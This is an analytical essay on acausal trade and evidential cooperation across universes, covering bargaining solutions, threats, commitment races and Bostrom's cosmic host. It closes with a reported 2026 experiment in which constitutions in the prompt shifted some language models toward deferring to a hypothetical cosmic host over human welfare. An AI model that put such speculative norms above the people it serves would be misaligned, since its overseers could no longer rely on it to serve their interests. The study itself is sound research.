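Let d be the chance that B exists and gives exactly when A gives. In all other cases, A receives nothing, whatever it does. If B would give the same amount as A, the earlier formula for a weak correlation applies, with d in place of r. A's best gift is then 100d²/(1 + d²) units. At that point, by giving another unit, A would lose as much forest at home as it could expect to gain elsewhere. A's expected total is 10√(1 + d²).

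The table compares these results with the gains under logarithmic returns, where each doubling of the resources spent on a goal adds the same amount of value. The logarithmic figures use Treutlein's formula.

| d | Best gift (square root) | A's expected total (square root) | Gain (square root) | Gain (logarithmic, 100 units) | Gain (logarithmic, a billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14.1 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
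| 0.5 | 20 | 11.2 | 12% | 29% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.5% | 2.7% | 8.4% |

With square-root returns, the gain is about 5d² for small d, so halving d cuts the gain to about a quarter. Treutlein finds the same pattern and calls it the "double decrease", a term from Stuart Armstrong.

Armstrong's model puts agents in separate rooms, each unsure whether anyone is in the others. With two rooms, raising the other agent's total by x lowers the giver's own by x²/2. If both agents certainly exist, each gives 1, loses 0.5 by giving and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5. If each thinks the other exists with probability q, each gives only q. The expected return is then q × q and the loss is q²/2, for a net gain of q²/2. Doubt therefore reduces both the chance of receiving a gift and the size of the gift. A's losses also grow roughly with the square of the gift, because giving B a small amount of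 value y lowers A's own total by about y²/20.

The double decrease is much weaker with logarithmic returns, especially when resources are vast. At d = 0.1, A would give about 9 of its 100 units instead of 1. With a billion units, the gain falls roughly in proportion to d. Treutlein connects this case with Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretotopia", in which having a trade at all matters far more than getting a bigger share of it. The assumption that a single unit is worth nothing affects the exact percentages but not the slower decline.

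More partners can make up for doubt about each one. If A has m possible partners, each with a different goal and the same d, its best total is 10√(1 + md²). A hundred partners with d = 0.1 are therefore as good as one certain partner, and A should give each of them half a unit. The gain depends on the variety of goals as well as the number of agents. But it also depends on the square root, which makes the first small amount spent on any goal very valuable. If each goal needed a few units before it produced any value, A could serve only a few partners, and much of the gain would disappear.

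In Armstrong's model, the gain grows in proportion to the number of partners certain to exist if A has to help each one separately. It grows faster if one action can help several at once, but in that case losing a partner also makes the remaining trades less efficient.

### Which values gain most

Diminishing returns help a trader only if they apply separately in each universe. Suppose A instead valued the square root of the total amount of forest across all universes. Without trade, it would have 100 units' worth of forest at home. After an even split, it would have 50 at home and 50 in B's universe. A would value both outcomes at √100, so it would gain nothing from the trade.

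Some values can't be measured by adding up what each region contains. Oesterheld suggests biodiversity as a possible example, since a species may matter less if it already exists elsewhere. *Acausal Trade* describes averages as almost impossible to trade over, because making more of what an agent wants can lower the average. It also gives the example of an agent who wants a network in which every member knows every other member's name. Nobody in another universe can enlarge that network, because its members would not know the new members' names.

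Agents gain much more reliably when their requests require little of the other party. Suppose A wants one small forest in B's universe to survive, and B has a similar wish for A's universe. To protect the forest, B must give up one unit, which means losing 0.05 in music, but the forest's survival is worth 5 to A. Each then gains 5d − 0.05, which is positive when d exceeds 1%. At d = 0.1, the gain is 0.45, about nine times what A can get at the same d by trading for forests at the usual rate. The gain also falls linearly with d, rather than with d², because doubt does not reduce the amount each agent gives. Oesterheld's suffering reducer, who can give up 1 to provide 100, is in a similar position.

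Agents with purely local values gain nothing, because no distant agent can serve those values. If agents care only partly about distant places, that discount multiplies with the discount for other doubts, d. If A and B each value the other's universe half as much as their own, and d is also 0.5, the calculation is the same as for full concern and d = 0.25. The gain is then 0.31, compared with 1.18 for full concern and d = 0.5.

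Common values have an advantage over rare ones. *Acausal Trade* points out that an agent will struggle to trade if its likely partners think agents like it are rare. For example, music-lovers who doubt that anyone wants forests will give little to forests, even if A, who wants forests, is certain that music-lovers exist.

Gains from trade are harder to find when values are linear, meaning that each extra unit is worth as much as the last. If A and B had linear values and were equally good at producing forests and music, the giver of each unit would lose exactly as much value as the recipient gained, so they would gain nothing from an even split. Differences in resources could still make trade worthwhile. In the example with the vast universe and the long-lasting one, each party can gain 400 by giving up 100, so any value of d above one quarter would be enough.

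Forethought's research note *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a limit on the gains from deals in which one product serves two linear goals. If one person values freedom, another values happiness, and each owns a galaxy, a deal could at most double what each has, even if a society could be almost perfectly free and almost perfectly happy. A hundredfold gain would require a product that is nearly ideal for a hundred value systems, which seems unlikely.

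The richest agents may have mostly linear values. Forethought argues that people with enormous wealth would quickly satisfy their other preferences, so the linear ones would determine most of their spending. If so, the two-universe example, because it uses a square root, overstates the gains available to the traders with the most resources.

### Goods that many agents value a little

Linear agents can gain far more if, besides their private goals, they all care slightly about the same thing. Forethought calls this a *moral public good*, using a term from Paul Christiano. It is something many people want for moral reasons but nobody values enough to fund alone, such as an end to poverty.

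In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which only they value, or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of the shared good. Without trade, they all choose simulations. If they all choose the shared good instead, each person gets a million galaxies of it rather than one galaxy of simulations, and so ends up a thousand times better off.

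People who can interact have trouble keeping such a bargain because each would rather let the others contribute. Forethought doubts that voluntary contracts can solve this problem in large groups. A contract that requires everyone to sign fails if one person refuses, and one that requires only 90% to sign gives each person a reason to stay out. Governments can force people to contribute by taxing them, but no government could tax agents in separate universes.

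ECL could remove the temptation to let others pay, because an agent who funds only its private goal has evidence that similar agents are doing the same. It also does not require many people to share power on Earth. Even a sole ruler could expect distant agents to match its spending on the shared good. Forethought says the agent should compare how much it prefers its private goal with this ratio:

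correlated agents who share the common value / correlated agents who share the private goal.

A should weight each agent by how strongly that agent's choice correlates with its own. Suppose one agent in a million shares A's private goal and always chooses as A does, while the rest share only the common value. If A's choice is 1% as good evidence about each of the others, then together they count about 10,000 times as much as the agents who share A's private goal. That is more than enough to justify funding a common good that A values a thousandth as much as its private goal. If A's choice is only 0.01% as good evidence, the ratio falls to about 100, and A should serve its private goal.

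The objection from shared origins applies here because, given the ratio, much of the gain disappears if correlated agents usually share their private goals too. Forethought's researchers disagree about how closely correlation and shared private goals are linked. But the argument can still work with a weak correlation with strangers when private goals vary widely. A also needs to know less than it would to give separate gifts, because it has to identify only a common value, not what each partner wants.

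What the shared good is may matter more than how strongly agents care about it. Once the ratio is high enough, a linear agent should devote all its resources to the shared good, even if it otherwise seems selfish. That could be bad if the shared value is a desire to punish wrongdoers excessively, a risk Forethought mentions.

Not every agent would respond in this way. Some people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so making the shared good effectively cheaper would not make them spend more on it. The argument also applies only to agents whose values partly overlap, because agents who want exactly the same things have no reason to trade, and those with nothing in common have no shared good to fund.

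### Helping those who cannot help back

In ECL, an agent can gain from agents other than those it helps. Treutlein describes three players, A, B and C, who help one another in a circle. A might be able to make music for B, B to make paintings for C, and C to plant forests for A. No two of them could trade alone, but all three gain if they all help.

Oesterheld describes a similar circle of six people who all think alike. Each can keep $2 or give the next person $5, so they get $5 each if everyone gives and $2 each if nobody does. If they played repeatedly, they could also cooperate causally, by each copying what the previous person did, but one person who failed to pass on the favour could break the chain. Superrational cooperation does not depend on any message travelling around the circle, so it works even if they play only once.

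The argument can hold even when the players do not help each other in a circle. In Oesterheld's "donation ladder", the players stand in a long line and can help only those further down, so nobody they help can repay them. The players do not know their own positions. A player who gives has evidence that the person before her gives too, so she expects $5 instead of the $2 she could keep.

But this cooperation can fail if the players know their positions. The first player has nobody above her, so she keeps her $2. The second can predict this and keeps hers too, as does each player after her. The players could avoid this by committing to give before learning their positions, or by being updateless from the start. Otherwise, as Oesterheld accepts, the first player does better by keeping her money.

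He applies the same reasoning to a powerful civilisation that finds a primitive one it could easily destroy. If the powerful civilisation does not know whether stronger ones exist, sparing the primitive one is evidence that stronger ones will spare it. Civilisations might hide their strength from one another to preserve this uncertainty. A civilisation that knew it was the strongest would lose this reason for restraint unless it was updateless.

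Help may also go in only one direction because of what agents value. Oesterheld imagines Luca, who cares only about conscious experience and believes that no computation can produce it. So Luca doesn't care what happens in a purely computational universe, but its inhabitants may care what happens in his. He can help them while giving up little, and doing so is evidence that agents in other universes will help him.

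If an agent helps only those who can help it in return, that is evidence that other agents are adopting the same rule. The agent would then lose help from everyone it cannot help. The one exception Oesterheld allows is excluding agents who do not cooperate superrationally at all, because a cooperator would not be excluded if others adopted the same rule.

### When the parties' situations differ

When the parties' situations differ, it is less clear what A's choice is evidence of. Suppose A has 100 units and B has 300. If A gives 50, B's matching choice might be to give 50 units or to give half of what it has, 150. In the first case A gets a value of 14.1 and B gets 22.9, and in the second both get 19.3. Both parties do better in either case than without trade, where A gets 10 and B gets 17.3, but A cannot tell which case its choice is evidence for.

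In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests that agents should decide on general resolutions instead of particular gifts. An agent might resolve to be more inclined to help the values of others with whom it is plausibly correlated, or to avoid seriously harming those values. An agent can more easily see what the same resolution would mean for someone in a different position, and all parties can gain if they stick to it. Finnveden suspects that more abstract decision procedures could extend cooperation to even less similar situations.

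This makes it easier for agents to match decisions, but harder to predict what each will do. Two agents might both resolve to be helpful and then disagree about how much help that requires.

A more precise resolution has a different problem. If A and B both resolve to give half their resources, each gets √50 plus the square root of half of B's resources. B gains from this only if it has less than about 583 units. A richer B would do better keeping everything, even if it were certain that A would give half, so it has reason to trade only if it can give less.

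## Agreeing on terms without communication

The case in which B had 300 units showed that it is unclear what "doing the same" as A would mean for a richer B. Now suppose B has 400 units, so that without trade A gets 10 and B gets √400, or 20. The table shows three ways B could match a gift of 50 units from A.

| What B matches | B's gift | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number of units | 50 | 14.1 | 25.8 |
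| The value A gives up (2.93) | 109 | 17.5 | 24.1 |
| The share of A's resources | 200 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Both parties do better than without trade in every row, but A prefers the last and B prefers the first.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

An outcome is *efficient*, or Pareto optimal, if neither party can gain without the other losing. Suppose that a share f of each universe's resources goes to forests. A's total is then 10√f + 20√f = 30√f, and B's is 30√(1 − f). If A's total is a and B's is b, then

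a² + b² = 900.

These are the only efficient outcomes. The first row of the table shows why the share must be the same in both universes. A splits its universe evenly, so it can exchange a little forest value for an equal amount of music value. B devotes only an eighth of its universe to forests, so it loses only 0.38 units of music value for each extra unit of forest value. If A made slightly more music and B replaced the lost forest value, A's total would stay the same and B's would rise.

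Treutlein proves a general version of this. Suppose each party maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The weights determine the rate at which it stops exchanging one party's value for another's. If two parties use different weights, they stop at different rates, and both could gain by shifting their choices in opposite directions. The proof assumes that values are additively separable, meaning each party's total is a sum of separate contributions from each universe, and that the parties' options vary smoothly. If the options change abruptly at some point, slightly different weights can lead to the same act, so the weights need not match exactly.

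### Compromise utility functions

Oesterheld recommends that all cooperators adopt the same compromise utility function,

w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one cooperator's utility function and the weights w give everyone the same gains from the compromise. A theorem based on the work of the economist John Harsanyi supports using a sum. It starts from the condition that if everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the compromise must rank it at least as high. Any compromise function that meets this condition is equivalent to a weighted sum, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights.

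"The same gains" is hard to define because utility has no natural unit. On the scale used so far, equal gains give A 15.6 and B 25.6. Counting each unit of music value as two wouldn't change B's preferences, but the same rule would give A 18 and B 24 on the original scale.

Oesterheld suggests normalising the utility functions by dividing out their variance, a measure of how widely each party's utility ranges over the possible outcomes. In support, Treutlein cites a 2020 result by William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord. Under strong assumptions of ignorance, equal variance makes each party equally likely to change which option comes out best. If A and B treat every size of gift as equally likely, their utilities have the same variance however much B owns. Their weights are then equal, and each gets 21.2.

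Treutlein objects that normalising can leave a party worse off than it would be without trade. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit of utility to give another player 3. The action that is best for the second player is already the best it can do for the first, so it has nothing to offer in return. Both utility functions have the same variance, so maximising the normalised sum requires the first player to accept the loss.

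The objection also applies where both parties could gain, so it is not enough for a defender to reply that this player has no reason to join because no deal could benefit it. If B had 900 units, it would get 30 without trade and only 28.3 with equal weights, even though another available outcome would give A 22.6 and B 33. Treutlein therefore recommends choosing the outcome first and deriving the weights from it.

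### The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions

A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one outcome, given the possible outcomes and the *disagreement point*, which is what each party gets if there is no trade. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, here (a − 10)(b − 20). The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution makes each party's gain proportional to its largest possible gain. A could get at most 22.4 without leaving B worse off than no trade, and B could get at most 28.3 without leaving A worse off, so their largest possible gains are 12.4 and 8.3.

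| Rule | A gives | B gives | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Equal weights | 50 | 200 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 68 | 129 | 17.0 | 24.7 |
| Nash | 68 | 128 | 16.9 | 24.8 |
| Equal gains | 73 | 108 | 15.6 | 25.6 |

Under the Nash solution, A gives away more than two thirds of its universe and B less than a third, but A still gains more because B's universe is so much larger.

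The Nash solution is the only one that meets four conditions. It must be efficient, treat the parties alike if they swap names, not depend on the units of utility, and not change when options it would not have selected are removed. Treutlein finds it equally appealing to replace the last condition with one from Terje Lensberg, which requires that if some parties' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they reach the same result as before. The Nash solution also results from models in which parties take turns making offers and each refusal carries a small risk that talks break down.

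Defenders of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution consider it fairer because a party with better prospects gets more. Treutlein objects that it ignores how many parties share a goal. If three parties are dividing a surplus and two of them want the same thing, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half the surplus to the shared goal, while the Nash solution gives that goal two thirds. This matters in a large universe, where some values have many more holders than others. When the parties are unsure of each other's values, Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution that weights each kind of agent by how common it is.

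Even choosing a named solution may not settle the terms, because it can be defined in different ways. Treutlein defines the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution using the best outcome each party could get, even if that outcome leaves the other worse off than no trade. On that definition, A and B could each get at most 30, and the solution gives A 18 and B 24.

### When the parties follow different plans

Suppose A and B each choose the efficient plan that is best for itself and leaves the other no worse off than without trade. Under A's plan, A gives 44.4 units and B gives 222. Under B's plan, A gives 88.9 and B gives 44.4. Each gives the amount its own plan assigns to it, so both give 44.4 units, and A gets 14.1 while B gets 25.5. Both gain from the trade, but the outcome is inefficient because A could have had 15.8 without any loss to B.

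They would not lose from any other mismatch of this kind either. A's total is what it keeps at home plus what it receives. Of all the efficient plans that leave neither party worse off, B's favourite makes both amounts smallest, and they still add up to 10. A therefore gets at least 10 whichever of these plans each party follows, and by the same reasoning B gets at least 20.

This guarantee depends on additive separability. Suppose A valued a forest only if the same species grew in both universes, and each party's plan specified a different species. Both could then give up resources without A gaining anything.

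Separability alone does not ensure that the players choose compatible acts. In another of Treutlein's examples, each player can transfer utility at a constant one-for-one rate, so many pairs of acts lead to the same even division. The first player might choose an act that gives it 2 and reduces the second's utility by 1, expecting the second to do the reverse. If the second instead chooses an act that gives each player 0.5, the second ends up 0.5 worse off than without a deal. A and B avoid this problem because, with diminishing returns, only one pair of gifts produces any given efficient outcome.

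B gets 25.5 if both agents favour themselves and only 24.8 if both follow the Nash solution. So even a perfect correlation between their choices, with both fair or both greedy, gives B no reason to prefer the Nash terms. This undermines any hope A has that choosing fair terms is evidence that B will choose them too.

### Dependency equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each party's act is best given what the others do, and its choice is no evidence about theirs. With separable values, the only such equilibrium is for everyone to serve their own goals. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's *dependency equilibrium* allows the acts to be correlated. Let s be a probability distribution over everyone's acts together. It is a dependency equilibrium if some sequence of distributions s₁, s₂, … approaches s, gives every act a positive probability at each step, and satisfies

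limᵣ E(uᵢ | aᵢ; sᵣ) ≥ limᵣ E(uᵢ | aᵢ′; sᵣ)

for every party i, every act aᵢ that has positive probability under s, and every alternative aᵢ′. In words, no act that a party might choose is worse news for it than any other act. The definition needs a sequence because nobody can calculate what an act would indicate if its probability is zero. For gifts that can be any size, Treutlein replaces single acts with small ranges of acts.

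He extends Spohn's folk theorem to parties who are unsure of each other's values. The theorem implies that a plan is a dependency equilibrium if every party does at least as well under it as in a Nash equilibrium. The proof constructs beliefs under which A and B almost certainly follow the plan, but B keeps everything if A does anything else. A then expects at most 10 from departing from the plan, so following it is best.

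The same construction works for every plan that leaves A with at least 10 and B with at least 20. These plans include the Nash solution, no trade, and one in which A gives 50 units and B gives only 10, which leaves A with 10.2 and B with 26.8. The equilibrium concept therefore doesn't determine what A should give, as Treutlein acknowledges. He also considers it too restrictive to assume that the parties have the same beliefs about each other's acts, unless something such as repeated dealings or mutual simulation brings those beliefs into line.

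Treutlein proposes that bargaining theory could supply a *focal point*, an option that many parties choose because it stands out. If humans settle on a simple rule with plausible axioms, similar reasoners elsewhere may well do the same. He favours the Nash bargaining solution partly because economists discovered it first and have written far more about it, though he admits this could be an accident of history. The solution also changes only slightly if one party is slightly wrong about the other's situation.

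However, dividing every universe evenly is simpler still. If A did that while B followed the Nash solution, they would get 18.4 and 23.6, so failing to find the same focal point would not be disastrous here.

### Threats and the disagreement point

All these calculations assume that without a deal, each party serves its own goals. In 1953, John Nash considered parties who instead choose their no-deal actions to improve their bargaining position. Suppose A could fill part of its universe with noise, lowering B's total by 20 and its own by 2. If this threat sets the disagreement point at 8 for A and 0 for B, the Nash solution gives A 23.3 and B 18.9, which is less than the 20 B would have had if neither party had ever considered trading.

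Treutlein shows that such outcomes are possible in general and can also be dependency equilibria. B would accept these terms if it believed that refusing was evidence that A would make the noise. Treutlein doubts that coercion should matter in ECL, where nobody issues a threat. But agents who work out terms by imagining a bargain might also imagine threats.

He points to 2022 work on threat-resistant bargaining by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, who proposed the *ROSE value*, a solution meant to stop agents from getting better terms by preparing to harm others. A rule with this property would give A nothing extra for its ability to make noise. But it would discourage A from preparing the threat only if A could predict that B follows the rule.

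### Groups that do better alone

With more than two parties, some may do better by leaving others out. Suppose A and B have 100 units each, and C wants paintings but has no resources. The Nash solution for all three gives A and B 13.3 each and C 6.7. If A and B traded only with each other, they would get 14.1 each, so both have a reason to exclude C.

An agreement is *coalitionally stable* if no group can make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein proves that with separable values a stable agreement always exists if a group that is thinking of leaving expects everyone else to choose the efficient response that is worst for the group. If the group instead expects the others to serve their own goals, a stable agreement may not exist. For example, two parties might cooperate by making something that a third party hates, leaving the third worse off than if nobody had traded. Treutlein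 suggests a different disagreement point that would guarantee stability.

In ECL, however, A and B cannot simply compare 14.1 with 13.3, because if they exclude agents who cannot help them in return, that is evidence that richer agents elsewhere do the same.

### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who choose purely by expected consequences have the same reason to commit first whenever they bargain, because each will give in to any commitment it learns about in time.

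An agent commits "first" here if it does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. A could therefore win the race by committing before it thinks about B, if B later works out what A has done. An agent that becomes updateless, and so follows whatever policy looked best at the outset, in effect makes many commitments at once. Thinking longer before committing may lead to better commitments, but it also increases the risk of learning about commitments that others have already made.

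Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into war.

A and B could fail in a similar way. If A insists on its Kalai-Smorodinsky total and B on its Nash total, their demands are incompatible, although the two solutions differ by less than 0.1 for each party. If each refuses to trade unless it gets its full demand, they fall back to 10 and 20. If each instead gave what its own rule required, both would get almost as much as they would under either rule.

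The danger is therefore greatest for traders who make their gifts conditional on detailed predictions of each other. ECL agents who act on a general resemblance make no such ultimatums. But Treutlein doubts that the two cases differ in principle. An agent trying to infer how similar minds would respond to its choice is already partly making that choice, because its own commitments may affect what those minds conclude.

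In April 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), suggested that an agent could resist such pressure by committing before it simulated the other. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal could stop a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster. A graded response might also achieve this. If A asked for slightly too much, B could reduce its gift just enough to leave A a little worse off than under B's terms, which would remove A's gain from overreaching while preserving most of the trade.

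### Safe Pareto improvements

A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how parties bargain that leaves everyone at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to Oesterheld's unpublished 2016 work on surrogate goals. An agent with a surrogate goal comes to care about something harmless, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent will target that instead.

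DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, define an SPI for parties who bargain through programs. It is a function f that turns any set of programs p into a new set such that

U(f(p)) ≥ U(p)

for every party, with at least one party strictly better off for some p. As DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out, the parties don't need to agree on what is fair. But nothing guarantees that they will adopt an SPI, and some may already have made commitments that rule it out.

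*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken. Each player gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Conceding is always worse for the second player than swerving, so neither player expects it.

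Before playing, the two players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and turn what they write into real moves and payments. A player who would have received v in the original game now receives ½v + 2.5, so the payoffs of −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5. Nobody can end up worse off than in the original game, and each player has the same reasons to write "dare" as they had to dare. They therefore benefit from the agreement even if they have completely different expectations about who will swerve.

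Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several versions of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. SPIs were more common and more valuable when players could also destroy some of their own utility, and especially when they could pay each other. A and B cannot pay each other across universes, although either could destroy its own resources. However, in a two-player game with no basic SPI, destroying utility can make only one player better off.

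Another of their results is less favorable for A and B. Suppose their bargaining would end with A's preferred terms, B's preferred terms, or no trade. Both sets of terms are efficient, so an SPI must leave them unchanged. A rescaling like the one in the Chicken example then can't change the payoffs from no trade either, because a straight-line rescaling that leaves two points on the scale unchanged leaves every other point unchanged too.

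DiGiovanni and colleagues' definition also allows *renegotiation*, in which programs replace a bad outcome with a better one. If A and B fail to agree, they might each give 10 units, for totals of 12.6 and 22.9. But making failure less harmful could also make each of them more willing to hold out for its preferred terms. The definition doesn't rule this out on its own, because it compares outcomes for a fixed set of original programs.

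A and B would also have trouble adopting an SPI. The Chicken players make a binding agreement together. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies promises that players can check by observing the game, but A and B cannot observe each other, so each would have to predict that the other had adopted the same SPI. Many games have several SPIs that favour different players, so choosing one is also a bargaining problem. In the 2026 experiments, allowing payments tended to make that problem harder.

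## Following shared norms instead of making separate deals

A and B struggle to settle terms because they are trying to make a separate deal. People avoid much bargaining by following norms. For example, a hiker who shuts a farmer's gate hasn't negotiated with the farmer and needs to know very little about him. Supporters of an idea called *acausal normalcy* think that civilisations out of contact should look for norms like this instead of trading partners.

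### From trades to norms

They object to the usual account of acausal trade, in which A simulates B simulating A until the two reach a deal, on the grounds that A and B can reason about each other with far less computation. An argument can refer to itself and still end after a few lines, as the proofs using Löb's theorem and Payor's lemma showed.

They also consider it wasteful to deal with one partner at a time. If A makes paperclips for a partner who likes them, only that partner has a reason to reward A, whereas if A makes something that most reasoners would endorse, many of them have a reason to reward A.

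Finally, civilisations can influence what the whole population values or tolerates. They can support rules against harming third parties, which are no harder to write down than trades. They can also refuse certain kinds of trade, much as a country imposes an embargo.

What is common and what is right then reinforce each other. A widespread practice stands out, so it becomes a natural focal point for agents looking for a rule everyone could accept, and their acceptance makes it more common still. Supporters think moral philosophers have been looking for such rules in roughly this way for centuries, by asking what anyone who reflected on how to behave would conclude.

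On this account, the best candidates for shared norms are about boundaries, such as cell membranes, skin, garden fences, computer firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. Most people find a boundary norm such as "Ask before entering my home" much more important than a norm such as "Copy this season's fashions". Similar norms require people to be honest with those who trust them, and aliens to get our consent before visiting Earth.

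Boundaries make good focal points because strangers can recognise a skin or a fence even if their values differ. Someone who reflects on a norm about fences can easily imagine others reflecting on the same norm. This reasoning leads to a familiar morality of nonviolence, honesty and consent. Supporters think it would gently push civilisations to behave this way without compelling them, and humans, who already know these norms, often break them.

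Norms of restraint can also work with much weaker correlations than gifts require. Suppose A's machines make a noise that B hates, and B's concert halls replace woodland that A values. Each would lose 0.1 by avoiding this harm and would spare the other a loss of 2. Restraint benefits A if B is more likely to show restraint when A does, by a margin (p − q) of more than 0.05. An even split requires a margin of more than 0.414. In a large population where A's choice is equally good evidence of everyone else's, restraint benefits A unless agents like A outnumber agents like B by more than 20 to one.

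One objection is that civilisations might not need norms, because they could merge their values into a compromise utility function, as Oesterheld recommends. Supporters answer that civilisations would need norms to merge, because they would have to decide whether to add or multiply utilities, and whether to give extra weight to a party that had deliberately exaggerated its preferences. This is a good reply, but A and B still face the same choice between bargaining solutions.

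### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers the subject from a newcomer's perspective. He uses *cosmic host* to mean the entity or group whose preferences and agreements dominate reality at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, the operators of a simulation we live in, or a god. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because there are so many ways one could exist.

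The host may care about places it does not control. Its concern might be benevolent, or one of its members might want us to act in a certain way because another member predicts our acts and responds to them. The host can influence these places indirectly if it does things their inhabitants value only when it predicts that they will behave as it wishes. This amounts to acausal trade with the host.

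Bostrom suggests two broad ways cosmic norms could arise. The members might develop similar values, for example because all societies with AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves are drawn towards the same ones. Or members with different values might coordinate, through contact or by predicting one another. Even enemies could support a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

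We would have a prudential reason to comply if the host's treatment of us, or of things we care about, depended on our conduct. Bostrom also gives three possible moral reasons:

- *Cosmic norms might be part of what makes acts right.* Moral truths could consist in facts about these norms, or about an idealised version of them.
- *We may owe others some deference.* If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if he is strong enough to get his way. Guests similarly follow house rules that they find odd.
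- *The host may know better.* If moral truths are independent of what anyone wants, we have little reason to think that our species is better at finding them than the average member of the host.

However, the train passenger has heard what the others want, while the host has made no request that we know of. Bostrom accepts that without such communication, we can learn the host's moral opinions only through our own moral thinking. He still finds it useful to imagine how a dispute would look to a disinterested observer, or to someone with a different evolutionary history. That is sensible, but people could do it without believing in a host.

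The claim that norms constitute morality has a different problem, which is that a cruel host could make cruelty right. Idealising the norms avoids this only if the ideal rules out cruelty for some reason other than the host's approval.

Bostrom describes a good cosmic citizen as cooperative and modest, but free to use some of its resources for its own purposes. The cosmic order would determine how much influence each citizen has. He lists possible rules, such as one vote per person, per civilisation or per joule of free energy, and says that we should not insist on whichever seems fairest to us. In the two-universe example, equal votes per civilisation would favour A, while votes by resources would favour B if B is richer.

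### What the host would have to be like

The case for complying with cosmic norms depends on several assumptions. Advanced civilisations must reason in ways that let them anticipate one another, and enough of them must be able to coordinate. They must have lasting preferences about distant places, and those preferences must give others a reason to comply. Someone outside this group must also be able to discover those preferences.

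Several of these could fail. Some civilisations might hide from possible enemies, or refuse on principle to interfere with others. Others might lie dormant for billions of years, until a colder universe makes computing more efficient. If most advanced civilisations are like this, the active ones may represent only a small minority. Coordination is also difficult when messages take thousands of years to arrive, and civilisations that no message can reach can only be predicted.

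If a rule holds only because one party can easily force everyone else to obey, it is closer to domination than to a norm. Weaker parties would still have a prudential reason to comply, but the moral reasons would be much less convincing.

### A test on language models

*ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi*, a 2026 forum post, describes a project that examined whether language models would defer to a cosmic host if instructed to. The project started with a 37-clause constitution, a document of principles for an AI system, modelled on one that the AI company Anthropic had published. Six simulated delegates proposed amendments. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, they represented Kantian ethics, consequentialism, contractualism, virtue ethics, the Kyoto School of Japanese philosophy and the cosmic host itself. A language model combined their proposals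 into two constitutions, one giving the host's existence 10% credence and the other 90%.

The researcher then put these constitutions in the models' prompts and presented 30 moral scenarios. In each, a model chose among answers that favoured human welfare, the reduction of suffering or the host's norms. The researcher ran most tests three times.

Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro favoured the host in 18% of its answers, compared with 3% to 7% for the Claude Opus models and at most 11% for the GPT models. The 90% constitution raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10% constitution lowered it by 15. The 90% constitution raised the figure by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 3 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.1 became less favourable to the host.

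To check whether Gemini was merely responding to talk of aliens and simulations, the researcher wrote another constitution that removed this talk but kept the instruction to choose policies that would work well if similar agents adopted them too. This version raised Gemini 3 Pro's figure by 25 points, more than the original had. But it also omitted a rule that gave preventing severe suffering absolute priority, and that rule had discouraged answers favouring the host in several scenarios.

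In one such scenario, serving the host meant letting trillions of simulated beings suffer. Several models that chose to serve the host without a constitution refused under the 90% version of the constitution. One of them, a Qwen model, argued that agents who tolerated such suffering would destroy the basis for cosmic cooperation.

The models also answered questions based on Newcomb's problem. The 90% constitution moved Gemini 3 Pro towards evidential answers by 29 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 12. Claude's small shift towards the host suggests that a model can favour evidential reasoning more without deferring much more to cosmic norms.

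These results are tentative. Three runs of 30 scenarios give only 90 answers, so a 3-point shift is about three answers. Language models wrote both the constitutions and the scenarios, which drew partly on science fiction. In a separate discussion, Gemini 3 Pro insisted that the 10% constitution expressed about 90% credence, so it may not have been following the text closely. As a useful control, the post suggests giving Gemini a constitution of similar length and structure but with scrambled content.

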